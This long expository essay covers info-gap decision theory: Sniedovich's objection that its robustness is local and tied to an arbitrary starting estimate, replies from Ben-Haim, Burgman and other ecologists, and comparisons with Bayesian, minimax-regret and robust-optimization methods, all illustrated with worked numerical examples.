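An example from his 2007 paper shows how the two approaches differ on this point. A stranger leaves four envelopes on a doorstep, each printed with the amounts it might contain, and the finder may open only one. One envelope contains either $201 or $202. Another contains either $2 or one of several much larger sums, up to $500 million. Maximin selects the envelope with $201 or $202. Many people would find that choice absurdly cautious, but it requires only the printed amounts. An info-gap analyst would also need a best estimate of what each envelope contains before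 choosing, and the envelopes don't provide one.

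## The objection that the result depends on an arbitrary starting estimate

Every info-gap analysis starts from a nominal estimate, but Ben-Haim recommends the method for when that estimate may be very wrong. Sniedovich thinks this is a contradiction. At the end of 2006 he began a public campaign against the use of info-gap analysis in Australia, where some ecologists had adopted it. His *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, which he wrote for the campaign, calls info-gap a "voodoo decision theory" because it turns what may be a wild guess into a supposedly robust decision.

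### The argument

The objection has four premises:

1. Under severe uncertainty, the true value may be far from the nominal estimate, and nobody knows how far.
2. Analysts measure an option's robustness outwards from the nominal estimate.
3. The measurement stops at the nearest value at which the option fails. Because the sets are nested, every larger set contains that failure too.
4. An option's robustness therefore carries no information about how it performs further away.

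Ranking options by robustness can therefore favour an option that works only near the estimate over one that works almost everywhere else. Sniedovich concludes that this kind of robustness is local, and that severe uncertainty requires global robustness, which depends on performance over the whole range of possible values.

Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100. Design A meets the requirement from 0 to 20, and design B meets it from 5 to 100. If the estimate is 10, design A first fails just above 20, so its robustness is 10. Design B first fails just below 5, so its robustness is 5. A robust satisficer would choose A, although A fails on 80% of the range and B fails on only 5%.

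If the estimate is 13 instead, A has a robustness of 7 and B has 8, so the ranking reverses. The ranking changes at an estimate of 12.5.

| Estimate | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 13 | 7 | 8 |
| 30 | 0 | 25 |
| 60 | 0 | 55 |

With an estimate of 10, design B would still have a robustness of 5 if it worked only from 5 to 15. Design A would still have a robustness of 10 if the unknown quantity could reach 1,000 and A failed at every value above 20. Sniedovich finds it absurd that the range of possible values can grow tenfold without changing the measured robustness.

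He does not object to the same calculation when the starting point is known. In one of his examples, a grower needs a climate control system for a greenhouse. If she knows she will grow strawberries, which need a certain temperature, it makes sense to ask how far the greenhouse can depart from that temperature before the system fails. But if she has to buy the system before she knows what she will grow, there is no natural temperature to start from.

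Sniedovich argues that Ben-Haim's 1996 book dealt with departures from known conditions, and that the later books wrongly applied the same method to guesses. However, the beam problem in the 1996 book already involved an estimated load with an error of unknown size. Sniedovich's distinction is still useful because it shows that the objection is to the quality of the estimate, not to the mathematics.

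### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim denies that the analysis is local. His reason is that the family of sets usually grows without limit.

This reply does not answer the objection. With an estimate of 10, the set for h = 50 contains every value from 0 to 60, but design A has already failed at a smaller h. The larger sets are part of the model but have no effect on the result.

Sniedovich also argues that an unlimited range makes the problem worse, because the region in which an option is known to work becomes vanishingly small compared with the whole range. This argument is weaker, because it applies to every option. Every beam has a finite strength, so if loads could be arbitrarily heavy, every beam's safe region would be vanishingly small by this comparison, which therefore could not help an engineer choose between beams.

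He is more convincing when he doubts that the ranges are really unlimited. In a scheduling problem from Ben-Haim's 2006 book, 16 tasks have expected durations of 1 to 6, and the project has a deadline between 21 and 30. The model allows each task to take any length of time, but any task longer than 30 would miss the deadline by itself, so an analyst could examine the whole range that matters.

Ben-Haim also replies that he does not assume the estimate is correct. He concedes that a different estimate usually leads to a different decision, but says the purpose of the analysis is to find out how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable.

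Info-gap analysis does not require a correct estimate, but ranking designs by their distance from failure still gives the starting estimate a special role. The size of the error a design can tolerate can also depend on whether the estimate is too low or too high. With an estimate of 10, design B still works if the estimate is 90 too low, but fails if it is more than 5 too high. B's robustness is the smaller number, 5, so it does not reflect how well B copes with high values.

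Jim Hall and Ben-Haim give a better defence in a 2007 article, which Sniedovich quotes. They argue that if decision-makers know anything, they know roughly where the centre of the range is, not where its limits are. Sniedovich replies that Hall and Ben-Haim are inconsistent, because they worry about how to specify the range of possibilities but accept an analysis confined to the area around one estimate. He also argues that if the estimate is good, the uncertainty is not severe, and if it is bad, there is no reason to search around it.

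That leaves out the cases in between, such as an engineer who may have good reason to start from a load of 1,000 N/m instead of 50,000, but has no trusted distribution and no idea how large her error could be. Her uncertainty is severe in Ben-Haim's sense, but her estimate is not a wild guess. Hall and Ben-Haim's defence works for her, but not for someone who has no more reason to start from one value than from another.

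### The exchange with Burgman

In October 2008 Mark Burgman, an ecologist and co-author of the rhino study, defended info-gap analysis in *Decision Point*, an Australian newsletter on environmental decisions. Sniedovich (2008) quotes and answers his main arguments in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*.

Burgman argued that managers eventually have to commit to one plan, such as buying a particular set of reserves or building a fence instead of moving a population. Once they have settled on a plan, however they chose it, they want to know how far its assumptions can be wrong before the outcome becomes unacceptable. He added that no method can guarantee that the true value lies in the safe region around the estimate.

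Sniedovich gave two main answers. The first was that choosing a plan does not reduce the uncertainty, so a check around a poor estimate is no more reliable after the choice than before it. The second was that ecologists had not been using the method as a final check on a decision already made. Regan and colleagues, for example, had presented it as a way to make decisions under severe uncertainty.

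Sniedovich's criticism of the published studies is correct, but the check is still useful, as Burgman says. Suppose a manager has chosen design B for other reasons, and her estimate is 10. A robustness of 5 means the design could fail if the true value is below 5, which is quite close to what she expects. She can then investigate whether such values are realistic, or modify the design to cope with them. Even if her estimate is poor, the check has found a real weakness in the plan.

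A high robustness is less informative. If the estimate is 60, design B has a robustness of 55, but it still fails at values below 5. Its owner might conclude from the high robustness that she has nothing to worry about, but she has little reason to dismiss those values if the estimate is poor.

Sniedovich sometimes overstates his case. In his reply to Burgman, he writes that under severe uncertainty the true value is very likely to be outside the safe region. He can't justify that claim if nobody can say how likely any value is. In his 2022 review, he makes the more defensible claim that there is no reason to assume the true value is near the estimate, which is enough to support his objection.

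### When an estimate is good enough

In some problems, the ranking does not depend on the estimate. Suppose one beam fails under loads above 1,500 N/m and another fails above 1,800 N/m. For any expected load below 1,500 N/m, the second beam can tolerate 300 N/m more additional load than the first. More generally, if an option works under every condition in which its rival works, it is at least as robust from any starting estimate.

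The estimate can change the ranking only if each option works under some conditions where the other fails. Only design A works below 5, and only design B works above 20. An analyst should therefore check whether the options fail under different conditions before worrying about the quality of the estimate. If they all fail in the same direction, as beams do under heavy loads, a poor estimate may misstate the robustness but will not change which option is best.

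Sniedovich compares info-gap analysis to a treasure hunt that searches only around Melbourne when the treasure could be anywhere in Australia. The analogy is misleading for problems like the beams, because the analyst is looking for the stronger beam and can identify it without finding the true load.

The estimate matters when choosing between designs A and B. Both work if the true value is between 5 and 20, so only values outside that range affect the choice. Design A is more likely to succeed than B only if the true value is more likely to be below 5 than above 20. An estimate of 10 supports choosing A if it gives the decision-maker good reason to believe this.

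For illustration, suppose the true value follows a normal distribution centred on 10 and cut off at 0 and 100. The chance of success then depends on how widely the values spread:

| Standard deviation | Chance that A works | Chance that B works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 86% |
| 20 | 55% | 87% |

The two designs are equally likely to work when the standard deviation is about 10. So the estimate is good enough to justify choosing A if errors are usually smaller than that, but not if they are usually much larger. Even for someone who does not trust any distribution, A's higher robustness is a poor reason to choose it if she would not be surprised by a true value above 20.

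A common defence is that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate, as Hall and Hamish Harvey assumed in a 2009 paper on flood risk. Sniedovich objects that this can be true even when the true value is probably far from the estimate. The calculation also shows that this defence is not sufficient, because values become less likely with distance in both rows of the table, but B is the better choice in the second.

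Info-gap theory gives little guidance on where the estimate should come from. Sniedovich complains that its users call the estimate "best" without explaining what makes it better than the alternatives, or what to do if there are several best estimates. This is a fair criticism, so a report of an info-gap analysis should give the evidence for the estimate and explain why nearby values are more credible than distant ones. If the analyst cannot do that, she has no good reason to rank options by how wrong the estimate can be before they fail.

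### Starting from several estimates

Sniedovich argues that repeating the analysis from other estimates does not solve the problem. Four estimates might produce four different recommendations (go north, south, east or west), and the analyst would need another theory to choose between them. The analyst would also have to ensure that the estimates represented the whole range.

Even when the analysis is repeated from several starting estimates, the result can depend on which ones are chosen. For designs A and B, starting from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 favours B four times out of five, but starting from 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 favours A every time. Because the estimates in the second set are close together, they are not much better than a single estimate.

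Sniedovich suggests that it would be simpler to test the options directly at points throughout the range. At 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, design A works at 3 of the 11 points and design B works at 10 of them. An analysis from a single estimate of 10 would not reveal this difference.

But counting points has the same problem as using a uniform distribution, because the result depends on how the analyst spaces the points. Suppose the quantity lies between 0.1 and 100, and she spaces the points evenly by order of magnitude, as she might for deaths or chemical concentrations. Design A then works at about 77% of the points and B at 43%. A global analysis doesn't rely on one estimate, but if it scores options by how much of the range they cover, someone has to decide how to measure the range.

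Repeating the analysis with different starting estimates can still show whether the choice depends on the estimate. In the rhino example, the estimated probability that demographic accidents were causing the decline was 0.5. The table below gives the robustness of captive breeding and a new reserve for estimates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with the probabilities of the other causes kept in the same proportions and the survival chances unchanged.

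| Estimated probability of demographic accidents | Captive breeding, requirement 0.12 | Reserve, requirement 0.12 | Captive breeding, requirement 0.07 | Reserve, requirement 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

If the manager requires an expected survival chance of 0.12, captive breeding is about twice as robust as the reserve whichever of the three estimates she starts from, so people who disagree about the probability can still agree on the choice. If she requires only 0.07, the more robust option depends on whether the estimate is above or below 0.5, so she needs better evidence about the cause of the decline or another way to choose.

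So Sniedovich is right that repeating the analysis does not give a rule for settling conflicts between estimates. But the estimates do not always conflict, and when they do, the manager learns which uncertainty matters most. The starting points should cover the values that informed people defend. In this example, a biologist who put the probability at 0.9 could reasonably object to the table.

### How opinion changed in ecology

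Early users in ecology were enthusiastic. In 2006 a group that included Burgman and Ben-Haim recommended info-gap analysis as standard practice in computer-aided planning of nature reserves. Sniedovich began his campaign against the method at the end of that year, and in 2007 he published what he describes as the first peer-reviewed article on the problem.

In a letter that Gelman (2009) published on his statistics blog, a reader described a fierce debate over info-gap theory between a botany department and a mathematics department. The reader suspected that the theory was a form of Bayesian decision-making that treats all values as equally likely, but designs A and B show that it is not. If all values from 0 to 100 were equally likely, B would have a 95% chance of working and A only 20%, yet info-gap analysis ranks A above B when the estimate is 10.

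In the same year, a report for the UK's environment department questioned the use of info-gap analysis for flood risk, calling it paradoxical that a method for severe uncertainty assumes the most likely future is already known. Sniedovich (2012) made his case to risk analysts in *Fooled by Local Robustness* and to applied ecologists in another 2012 paper with the same main title.

In 2013, Keith Hayes and colleagues published a review of ecological studies. According to the extracts that Sniedovich reproduces, they advised ecologists not to use info-gap analysis as a default under severe uncertainty. Their concerns included its sensitivity to the initial estimate and its local analysis. They asked ecologists to explain why the method should give useful answers in their particular case, but did not tell them to abandon it.

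McCarthy, who had used info-gap analysis himself, writes in his 2014 review that he now agrees with critics that the theory overstates the level of uncertainty it can handle. He thinks an analyst needs "a reasonable best guess", because different starting values produce different answers and she would otherwise have no basis for choosing between them. He also suggests that Sniedovich's mathematics and talk of voodoo may have made the argument harder for ecologists to appreciate.

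McCarthy considers a manager deciding how long to search a site for an invasive plant. A longer search costs more, but missing the plant leads to a much larger cost later. The manager is unsure of the detection rate and of the extra cost of missing the plant. McCarthy varied the starting values and the assumptions about error, and found that the most robust search time changed.

How much the result changes with the starting estimate depends on the case. Suppose the plant is present, and controlling it takes 1 hour if the manager finds it and an estimated 7 hours more if she misses it. She wants the expected total to be no more than 5 hours, and the estimates of the detection rate and the extra time can be wrong by the same factor. If the estimated detection rate is 2 an hour, the most robust search takes about 2.9 hours and tolerates errors of up to a factor of 2.2. If the estimated rate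 is 1 an hour, the search takes about 2.6 hours but tolerates errors of only a factor of 1.4. Halving the estimated rate barely changes how long she should search, but it greatly reduces how much error the plan can tolerate.

McCarthy also argues that the method does not avoid the difficulty of choosing a probability distribution, because the analyst still has to choose a central value and a model of the errors around it. He considers this broadly equivalent to choosing the centre and spread of a distribution. But he still thinks the method can help analysts study variation around a reasonable estimate, which is close to the use Burgman defended in 2008.

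Burgman and Helen Regan continued to defend info-gap analysis in 2014. In a passage that McCarthy quotes, they argue that people often cannot guess probability distributions reliably, so it may be more practical to test how far one can depart from a model before the ranking of decisions changes. Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, replied that older methods already did the same job as info-gap theory. His objection does not show that the test is useless when the model is reasonable.

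Info-gap analysis remained in use after the criticism. Ecologists were still publishing info-gap studies in 2014, and in 2019 Ben-Haim contributed a chapter to a book on decision-making under deep uncertainty, another name for severe uncertainty. The chapter led Sniedovich to revive his campaign at the end of 2021. In a review posted in January 2022, he repeats that an option can be very robust near the estimate and very fragile elsewhere, and says analysts should examine the whole range of possible values, or at least a sample large enough to represent it.

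A keynote presentation from Technion (2022), which draws on info-gap theory, advises strategic planners to seek diverse perspectives rather than "the single best model". A planner who followed this advice would have several starting estimates for an info-gap analysis and could check whether they led to the same choice, although the presentation is not a reply to Sniedovich.

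## How the scale of error is chosen, and whether robustness tracks the chance of success

An info-gap analyst needs a starting estimate and an error scale, which is a rule for judging which deviations from the estimate count as equally large. When several things are uncertain, the scale gives each one a weight, and the weights can determine which option ranks as the most robust.

Suppose a town can take its water from a river or a well. The river meets demand even if its flow is 20% below the estimate, and the well does even if its yield is 30% below. If equal percentages count as equal errors, the robustness is 0.2 for the river and 0.3 for the well, so the well is preferable. But a geologist may judge the yield to be twice as uncertain as the flow. At a horizon h, the flow can be wrong by h and the yield by 2h. The well's robustness is then only 0.15, while the river's is still 0.2, so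 the river is preferable.

If a plan tolerates an error e in its one unknown, and that unknown has the weight w, then

$$\hat h=\frac{e}{w}$$

The river plan is more robust whenever the yield's weight is more than 1.5 times the flow's, so the town doesn't need an exact weight. If geologists think yields are two to four times as uncertain as flows, that settles the choice in favor of the river plan. If they would accept any ratio from one to three, either plan could be more robust, and the town needs better information about the well.

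### Percentages and factors

With only one unknown there are no relative weights to choose, but the scale of error can still matter. Suppose the organizers of a festival expect 1,000 visitors. One plan loses money if fewer than 500 come, and another becomes dangerously crowded if more than 1,600 come. On a percentage scale, the first plan tolerates an error of 50% and the second 60%. On a scale of factors, where half the estimate is as far away as double, the first tolerates a factor of 2 and the second only 1.6. Changing the scale therefore reverses the ranking, even though the information about the festival is the same.

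The two scales disagree because one plan fails when attendance is low and the other when it is high. If both plans failed only when attendance was high, the one with the higher limit would be more robust on either scale. Doubling every weight, or replacing h by its square, would not change a ranking, because the same sets would stay in the same order. The analyst's main decision is how to weigh errors in one direction, or in one unknown, against errors in another.

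### Searching for an invasive plant

The search for an invasive plant that McCarthy analyses shows how much these choices can matter when one plan depends on two unknowns. Let x be the number of hours that the manager searches. If she comes across plants at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance that she misses a plant that is there is e^(−λx). Controlling the plant takes c_c hours if she finds it and c_e hours if she misses it and has to deal with it later. If P is the probability that the plant is present, the expected total time is

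$$L(x)=x+P\left[c_c+(c_e-c_c)\,e^{-\lambda x}\right]$$

As before, suppose the plant is present and control takes 1 hour if she finds it. Her uncertain estimates are 2 detections an hour for λ and 7 hours for r = c_e − c_c, the time a miss would add.

McCarthy compares two error models. In both, the detection rate can fall to its estimate divided by 1 + h, which keeps it above zero. The extra time can rise to 7(1 + wh) hours in the multiplicative model and 7 + wh hours in the additive model. The weight w sets how fast the range for the extra time widens compared with the range for the detection rate. The models also have different upper limits for the detection rate, but these have no effect here because a high rate only helps.

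The worst case at any h is the lowest detection rate together with the highest extra time. For each h, the analyst finds the search time with the lowest worst-case total, and then increases h until that total reaches the manager's limit. In the multiplicative model with w = 1, the answer is a fixed share of the time left after the hour for control:

$$x=(L_c-1)\,\frac{\ln 14}{1+\ln 14}\approx 0.73\,(L_c-1)$$

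where L_c is the limit on the expected total and 14 is the product of the two estimates.

McCarthy found that the most robust search time depends on the error model and on w. Solving his equations for limits of 5 and 10 hours gives these results:

| Error model | w | Search time, 5-hour limit | Robustness, 5-hour limit | Search time, 10-hour limit | Robustness, 10-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
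| Multiplicative | 1 | 2.9 hours | 1.2 | 6.5 hours | 3.9 |
| Multiplicative | 2 | 3.0 hours | 1.0 | 6.9 hours | 3.3 |
| Additive | 1 | 2.6 hours | 1.8 | 5.0 hours | 7.0 |
| Additive | 2 | 2.7 hours | 1.6 | 5.7 hours | 5.7 |

McCarthy calls the choice of error model "largely arbitrary", but in this problem a manager who can say roughly how reliable her two estimates are can choose between the models. At h = 1 with w = 1, the detection rate halves in both models, but the extra time rises from 7 hours to 14 in the multiplicative model and only to 8 in the additive one. The additive model therefore assumes that the extra time is known much more accurately, and it gives the same results as a multiplicative model with a weight of 1/7.

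She would also lose little robustness by picking the wrong model. Suppose she searches for 2.6 hours, the best time under the additive model with w = 1, when the multiplicative model with w = 1 is the right one. Her plan then tolerates errors of a factor of 2.18 instead of 2.20 with the 5-hour limit, and 4.7 instead of 4.9 with the 10-hour limit. The scale has a small effect because she can choose any search time, and times near the best one are almost as robust, whereas a town that must choose between a river and a well has no intermediate option.

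The robustness values differ much more. A value of 1.8 in the additive model is no better than 1.2 in the multiplicative model, because the two values measure different things. Anyone who reports a robustness should therefore state what an error of that size would mean for each unknown.

### The concerns of Hayes and colleagues

*Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) reviews how ecologists use the method and raises four concerns: the choice of scale, the method's sensitivity to the starting estimate, its local analysis, and analysts' unofficial use of judgements of plausibility.

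An info-gap model doesn't specify which values are likely. But analysts who recommend the more robust option usually argue that large errors are less plausible than small ones. Hayes and colleagues object that this is "incompatible with the theory's core premise", in a passage Sniedovich quotes in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*. Hayes had put it more gently in a 2011 report for an Australian risk research centre, which Sniedovich discusses in *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*. He wrote that analysts who turned to info-gap theory to avoid specifying a distribution "may be disappointed to find that they need to specify the plausibility" of possible values.

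This criticism is correct, but it does not make the calculation useless. The analyst can state her judgement of plausibility openly, for instance that well yields are usually further from their estimates than river flows are from theirs, and others can then challenge it. Hayes himself credited the method with making uncertainty central to the decision. He also thought that low robustness at the point where the ranking of two options reverses was a useful warning that nobody yet knows enough to choose between them.

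Hayes and colleagues add that ecologists have applied the method almost entirely to uncertain numbers, and have usually ignored errors in the structure of the model and dependence between the unknowns. Both can matter more than the error scale, as the search problem shows. With a 5-hour limit and the multiplicative model, a search of 2.9 hours tolerates errors of up to a factor of 2.2. If one plant in ten grows where no search would find it, the chance of a miss never falls below 10%, and the same search tolerates a factor of only about 1.4. No value of h in the original model covers this possibility, because every set in that model contains only cases where a long enough search finds everything.

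Dependence between the errors can also work in the other direction. The analysis assumes that a low detection rate and a high cost of missing the plant can occur together. If plants that are hard to find are small ones that spread slowly, the two errors may never coincide. The 2.9-hour search would then tolerate errors of up to a factor of about 3.1.

Defenders of info-gap theory can reply that analysts also have to choose the form of a probability model. McCarthy accepts this, and cites a study in which the best division of money between a species' survival and its breeding success depended on the distribution the analysts assumed. But he thinks info-gap theory has the same problem, since its error models are about as hard to choose as distributions.

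### When more robustness means a better chance

Ben-Haim has tried to connect robustness with the chance of success without requiring the analyst to know any probabilities. In the abstract of a talk, *Info-Gaps Methods for Decision Support*, Ben-Haim (2007) announced theorems according to which robust satisficing gives a better chance of survival under severe uncertainty than choosing the option that the best available model predicts will turn out best. The abstract gave no conditions. Ben-Haim (2014), in *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival*, says the result holds only under certain conditions, and Ben-Haim (2016), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, sets them out with proofs.

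He calls the results proxy theorems, because they say when robustness can stand in for the probability of success:

$$\hat h(d_1,r_c)>\hat h(d_2,r_c)\iff P(d_1\text{ meets }r_c)>P(d_2\text{ meets }r_c)$$

All three theorems require that the result depend on a single uncertain number and never get better as that number moves in one direction. A beam under a uniform load is an example, since a heavier load always bends it more.

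The most general theorem adds a condition that Ben-Haim calls coherence between the info-gap model and the true distribution. Suppose that high values of the unknown are harmful. Each option's critical value is the highest value at which it still meets the requirement, and its room at a horizon h is the distance from the top of its error set to that critical value. Coherence means that the option with the higher probability of staying below its critical value also has the greater room, both when h equals the first option's robustness and when h equals the second's.

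This condition nearly assumes the conclusion. The probability of staying below the critical value is the probability of success. At the horizon equal to option 2's robustness, option 2 has no room left, so option 1 has more room exactly when it is more robust. Coherence therefore means little more than that the two rankings agree. The theorem is correct, but an analyst who doesn't know the distribution cannot use it to check whether the rankings agree.

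The two special cases are more useful. In one, neither the error sets nor the probabilities depend on the option chosen. Each option then succeeds for all values up to its critical value. The option with the higher critical value succeeds whenever the other does, so it is at least as robust and, whatever the distribution, at least as likely to succeed.

Ben-Haim applies this to a foraging animal that has one day to collect enough energy to survive the night. One site supplies 1.0 unit a day for certain. Another should supply 1.1, but that estimate is very uncertain. The animal expects 1.09 units if it spends a tenth of the day at the known site and 1.06 if it spends four-tenths there. If it needs only 0.9 units, the second plan is more robust despite its lower expected intake. It is also at least as likely to succeed, because it works if the uncertain site supplies at least 0.83 units a day,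 whereas the first plan requires at least 0.89. By the same reasoning, an animal that needs 1.05 units should take the first plan.

So optimizing the best model can give a lower chance of survival, as Ben-Haim says. But in cases like this, comparing the critical values, 0.83 and 0.89, is enough to see this without an info-gap model. Neither the starting estimate nor the error scale affects the comparison.

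In the other special case, the options have different distributions, but a transformation can give them all the same one. For example, the analyst might subtract each option's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Robustness tracks the chance of success if errors are measured in the transformed units.

For a required profit of $5,000, the steady and volatile funds from the earlier example have robustness of 2.5 and 1, respectively. If their profits follow normal distributions around the expected $10,000, with standard deviations of $2,000 and $5,000 to match the error sets, their chances of success are 99% and 84%. If both standard deviations are actually three times as large, the chances fall to 80% and 63%, but the steady fund is still more likely to succeed. The investor needs to know only the relative size of the errors. This is the best argument for robustness in the proxy theorems,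 because people can often judge which of two estimates is less reliable when they cannot say how wrong either might be.

If she misjudges the relative size of the funds' errors, the more robust fund can be the one less likely to succeed. Suppose the steady fund's expected profit is $9,000 and she treats equal dollar errors as equally large. The steady fund tolerates a shortfall of $4,000 and the volatile fund one of $5,000, so she picks the volatile fund. With the original standard deviations, its chance of success is 84%, against 98% for the steady fund. An analyst who wants robustness to indicate the chance of success should therefore base the error scale on the errors that actually occur. This is why the confidence ranges based on past data worked better for the power network than equal percentages did.

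Ben-Haim argues that requiring a single unknown is less restrictive than it looks, because an analyst can combine many unknowns into one, such as the total return on a portfolio. This often works, but the combined quantity may depend on which option the analyst chooses. A portfolio's return has a different distribution for each mix of investments, so the analyst again needs to know how the errors compare.

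Ben-Haim also suggests that decision-makers might come to use suitable error sets by trial and error, without knowing the distribution, because animals or firms whose sets happen to suit their environment survive more often. That is plausible for an animal that forages every day, but it doesn't help a manager with one population of rhinos. He acknowledges that the conditions may not hold in practice, and adds in his answers to common questions that even the highest achievable probability of success might be very small.

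### A case where the two rankings disagree

Suppose the error in an estimate is u. Option A meets the requirement if u is between −2 and 2, and option B meets it if u is −1 or more. On a scale that treats positive and negative errors alike, A's robustness is 2 and B's is 1.

Now let u follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so that the estimate is right on average and small errors are always more likely than large ones. These are favourable conditions for info-gap analysis, but the better option still depends on the standard deviation:

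| Standard deviation | A succeeds | B succeeds | Chance that only A works (u from −2 to −1) | Chance that only B works (u above 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| 5 | 31% | 58% | 8% | 34% |

Both options work when u is between −1 and 2. Only A works when u is between −2 and −1, and only B works when u exceeds 2. When errors are usually small, u falls between −2 and −1 more often than it exceeds 2, so A is more likely to succeed. When errors are usually large, u exceeds 2 more often, so B is more likely to succeed. The options are equally likely to succeed when the standard deviation is about 1.9. Under severe uncertainty, the analyst doesn't know whether the standard deviation is above or below that figure, and the robustness values are 2 for A and 1 for B in either case.

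The special cases of the proxy theorems do not cover this example, because both positive and negative errors can make A fail. Changing the units would not help, since any scale that treats positive and negative errors alike ranks A first. The sets of errors defined by such a scale have the same symmetry as the distribution, so a scale can reflect the pattern of errors well and still rank the options wrongly.

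Robustness does give a minimum for the chance of success. An option works everywhere in the set whose size equals its robustness, so its chance of success is at least the probability of that set. With a standard deviation of 5, this minimum is 31% for A and 16% for B. If both options share the same sets and distribution, the more robust one has a minimum at least as high as the other's. But robustness doesn't count values farther from the estimate than the nearest failure, even if the option works there. B works at every value above 1, so its actual chance of success is 58%.

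The disagreement cannot arise if one option's acceptable values include all of the other's, as with two beams that both fail under heavy loads. If B worked only from −1 to 1.5, A would work whenever B did, and no distribution could make B more likely to succeed. Ben-Haim likewise explains that, in general, the error sets are nested but the sets of values at which two options succeed need not be. When the success sets are not nested, either option may be more likely to succeed.

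An analyst can often check for this without choosing any probabilities. In the search problem with a 5-hour limit, a search of 2.9 hours tolerates a higher cost of missing the plant than a search of 2.6 hours if the detection rate is above about 0.8 an hour, and a lower cost if the rate is below that. Each search succeeds under some conditions where the other fails, so the more robust one need not be the more likely to succeed.

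### The Bayesian objection

Some statisticians think a decision-maker should use probabilities from the start. *What is Info-Gap Theory?* (Gelman, 2009) includes a letter in which the statistician David Fox quotes a general argument for this view. The argument relies on a complete class theorem that Wald proved in 1950.

A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Roughly, the theorem is that every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, one that gives the best expected result for some probability distribution over the states. So it seems that either an info-gap analyst could have reached her decision with probabilities, or some other rule is never worse than hers and sometimes better. The paper that Fox quoted reports that many people therefore consider it pointless to work outside the Bayesian framework.

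However, the theorem does not determine which distribution to use. In the example above, A is the better bet if the standard deviation is below about 1.9, and B is better if it is above. A Bayesian could justify either choice, and someone with no idea of the standard deviation learns nothing from being told that a suitable one exists. She can still use the 1.9 threshold as a check. If she prefers A because it is more robust, she can ask whether she believes that errors are usually that small.

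In a comment below the letter, Sniedovich also argued that no Bayes rule can reproduce some maximin choices, and therefore some info-gap choices. Suppose there are two possible states. Option X yields 10 in the first and nothing in the second, Y yields nothing in the first and 10 in the second, and Z yields 4 in both. Maximin selects Z. But whatever the probabilities of the states, X or Y has an expected payoff of at least 5, so a Bayesian who maximizes expected payoff never selects Z.

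The theorem still holds in this example because it allows options to be chosen at random. Tossing a coin to choose between X and Y gives an expected payoff of 5 in each state, which beats Z. That is a good reason to avoid Z if only the average payoff matters. But if the decision-maker needs a payoff of at least 4, as a robust satisficer might, Z is certain to succeed and the coin toss fails half the time. A Bayesian who cared only about meeting the requirement would also choose Z. So the objection depends on how one values the outcomes, and it is weak when the requirement marks a real threshold.

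Gelman himself doubted that working outside the Bayesian framework is pointless, although he found the Bayesian approach sufficient for his own work and did not judge info-gap theory. Radford Neal, another commenter, gave a more practical reason to prefer probabilities, that they can expose mistakes. Someone who states the probabilities of rain, of a flood, of a flood given rain and of rain given a flood may find that the four numbers are inconsistent. Neal wondered whether info-gap theory had any such check. The weights in an error scale have no comparable consistency rule, so an analyst has to test them against past errors or other people's judgement.

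Wald's theorem points to one weakness that is easy to fix. Robustness depends only on whether an option meets the requirement, so two options can tie even if one gives a better result in every state. If they share the same error sets, the worse option can never be strictly more robust, but an analyst who looks only at the robustness values could still pick it. Removing any option that another beats in every state before comparing the rest prevents this.

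## Other robust decision methods and how their results compare

An info-gap analyst must supply a nominal estimate, an error scale and a requirement. Other methods for choosing without trusted probabilities need different inputs, so an analyst who cannot justify a nominal estimate may still be able to use one of them.

### Minimax regret and robust optimization

An option's regret is how far its result falls short of the best result that any option would have given under the same conditions. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a less cautious alternative to maximin. The decision-maker finds each option's greatest regret over a set U of possible conditions, and chooses the option for which it is smallest:

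$$\min_{d}\ \max_{u\in U}\left[\max_{d'}R(d',u)-R(d,u)\right]$$

She needs the set U and the result of every option under each condition in it, but no nominal estimate and no requirement.

One drawback is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third, even when the rule rejects the third. In the earlier flood example, defence A would bring net benefits of 9, 7 and 1 at low, middle and high river levels, and defence B would bring 6, 5 and 4. Both have a greatest regret of 3, so they tie. If the town also considers a third defence with benefits of 11, 0 and 0, B's greatest regret rises to 5 and A wins. If the third defence's benefits are 1, 1 and 7 instead, A's greatest regret rises to 6 and B wins.

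Minimax regret can also give too little protection. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, consider a firm that chooses where to put a depot from an uncertain prediction of where its customers will be. In their example, the minimax-regret location was worse than the location chosen by trusting the prediction, both when the prediction was right and in the worst case for every size of error. This can happen because a missed saving in good conditions adds as much to regret as an equal loss in bad ones.

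Robust optimization applies maximin to a set of possible conditions that the analyst fixes in advance, and has efficient algorithms for large problems. The main input is the size of the set. Statistics can supply this size if the estimate has an error bound, as the average of many similar measurements does. Kurtz and van Parys point out that modern machine-learning predictions are often accurate but have no useful bound. A set large enough to be certain to contain the true conditions may then give a worthless guarantee. For example, if the clinic choosing a back-up battery could not rule out an error of 8, neither battery would guarantee any power.

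### The search problem under other rules

McCarthy applies several of these rules to the search for an invasive plant. This time the manager knows that she would detect the plant at a rate of 2 an hour and that missing it would add 7 hours of work, but not whether the plant is there. As before, control takes 1 hour if she finds it. A search of x hours costs her x hours if the plant is absent, and on average

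$$x+1+7e^{-2x}$$

hours if it is present.

Under maximin, the worst case is always that the plant is present. The expression above is smallest when 14e^(−2x) = 1, which gives x = ½ ln 14, or about 1.32 hours.

For minimax regret, the best choice if the plant is absent is not to search, so the regret is x. If the plant is present, the regret is the expected total minus 2.82 hours, the lowest total she could have achieved. A longer search increases the first regret and, up to 1.32 hours, reduces the second. The greater of the two is smallest where they are equal:

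$$x=\tfrac12\ln\frac{14}{1+\ln 14}\approx 0.67$$
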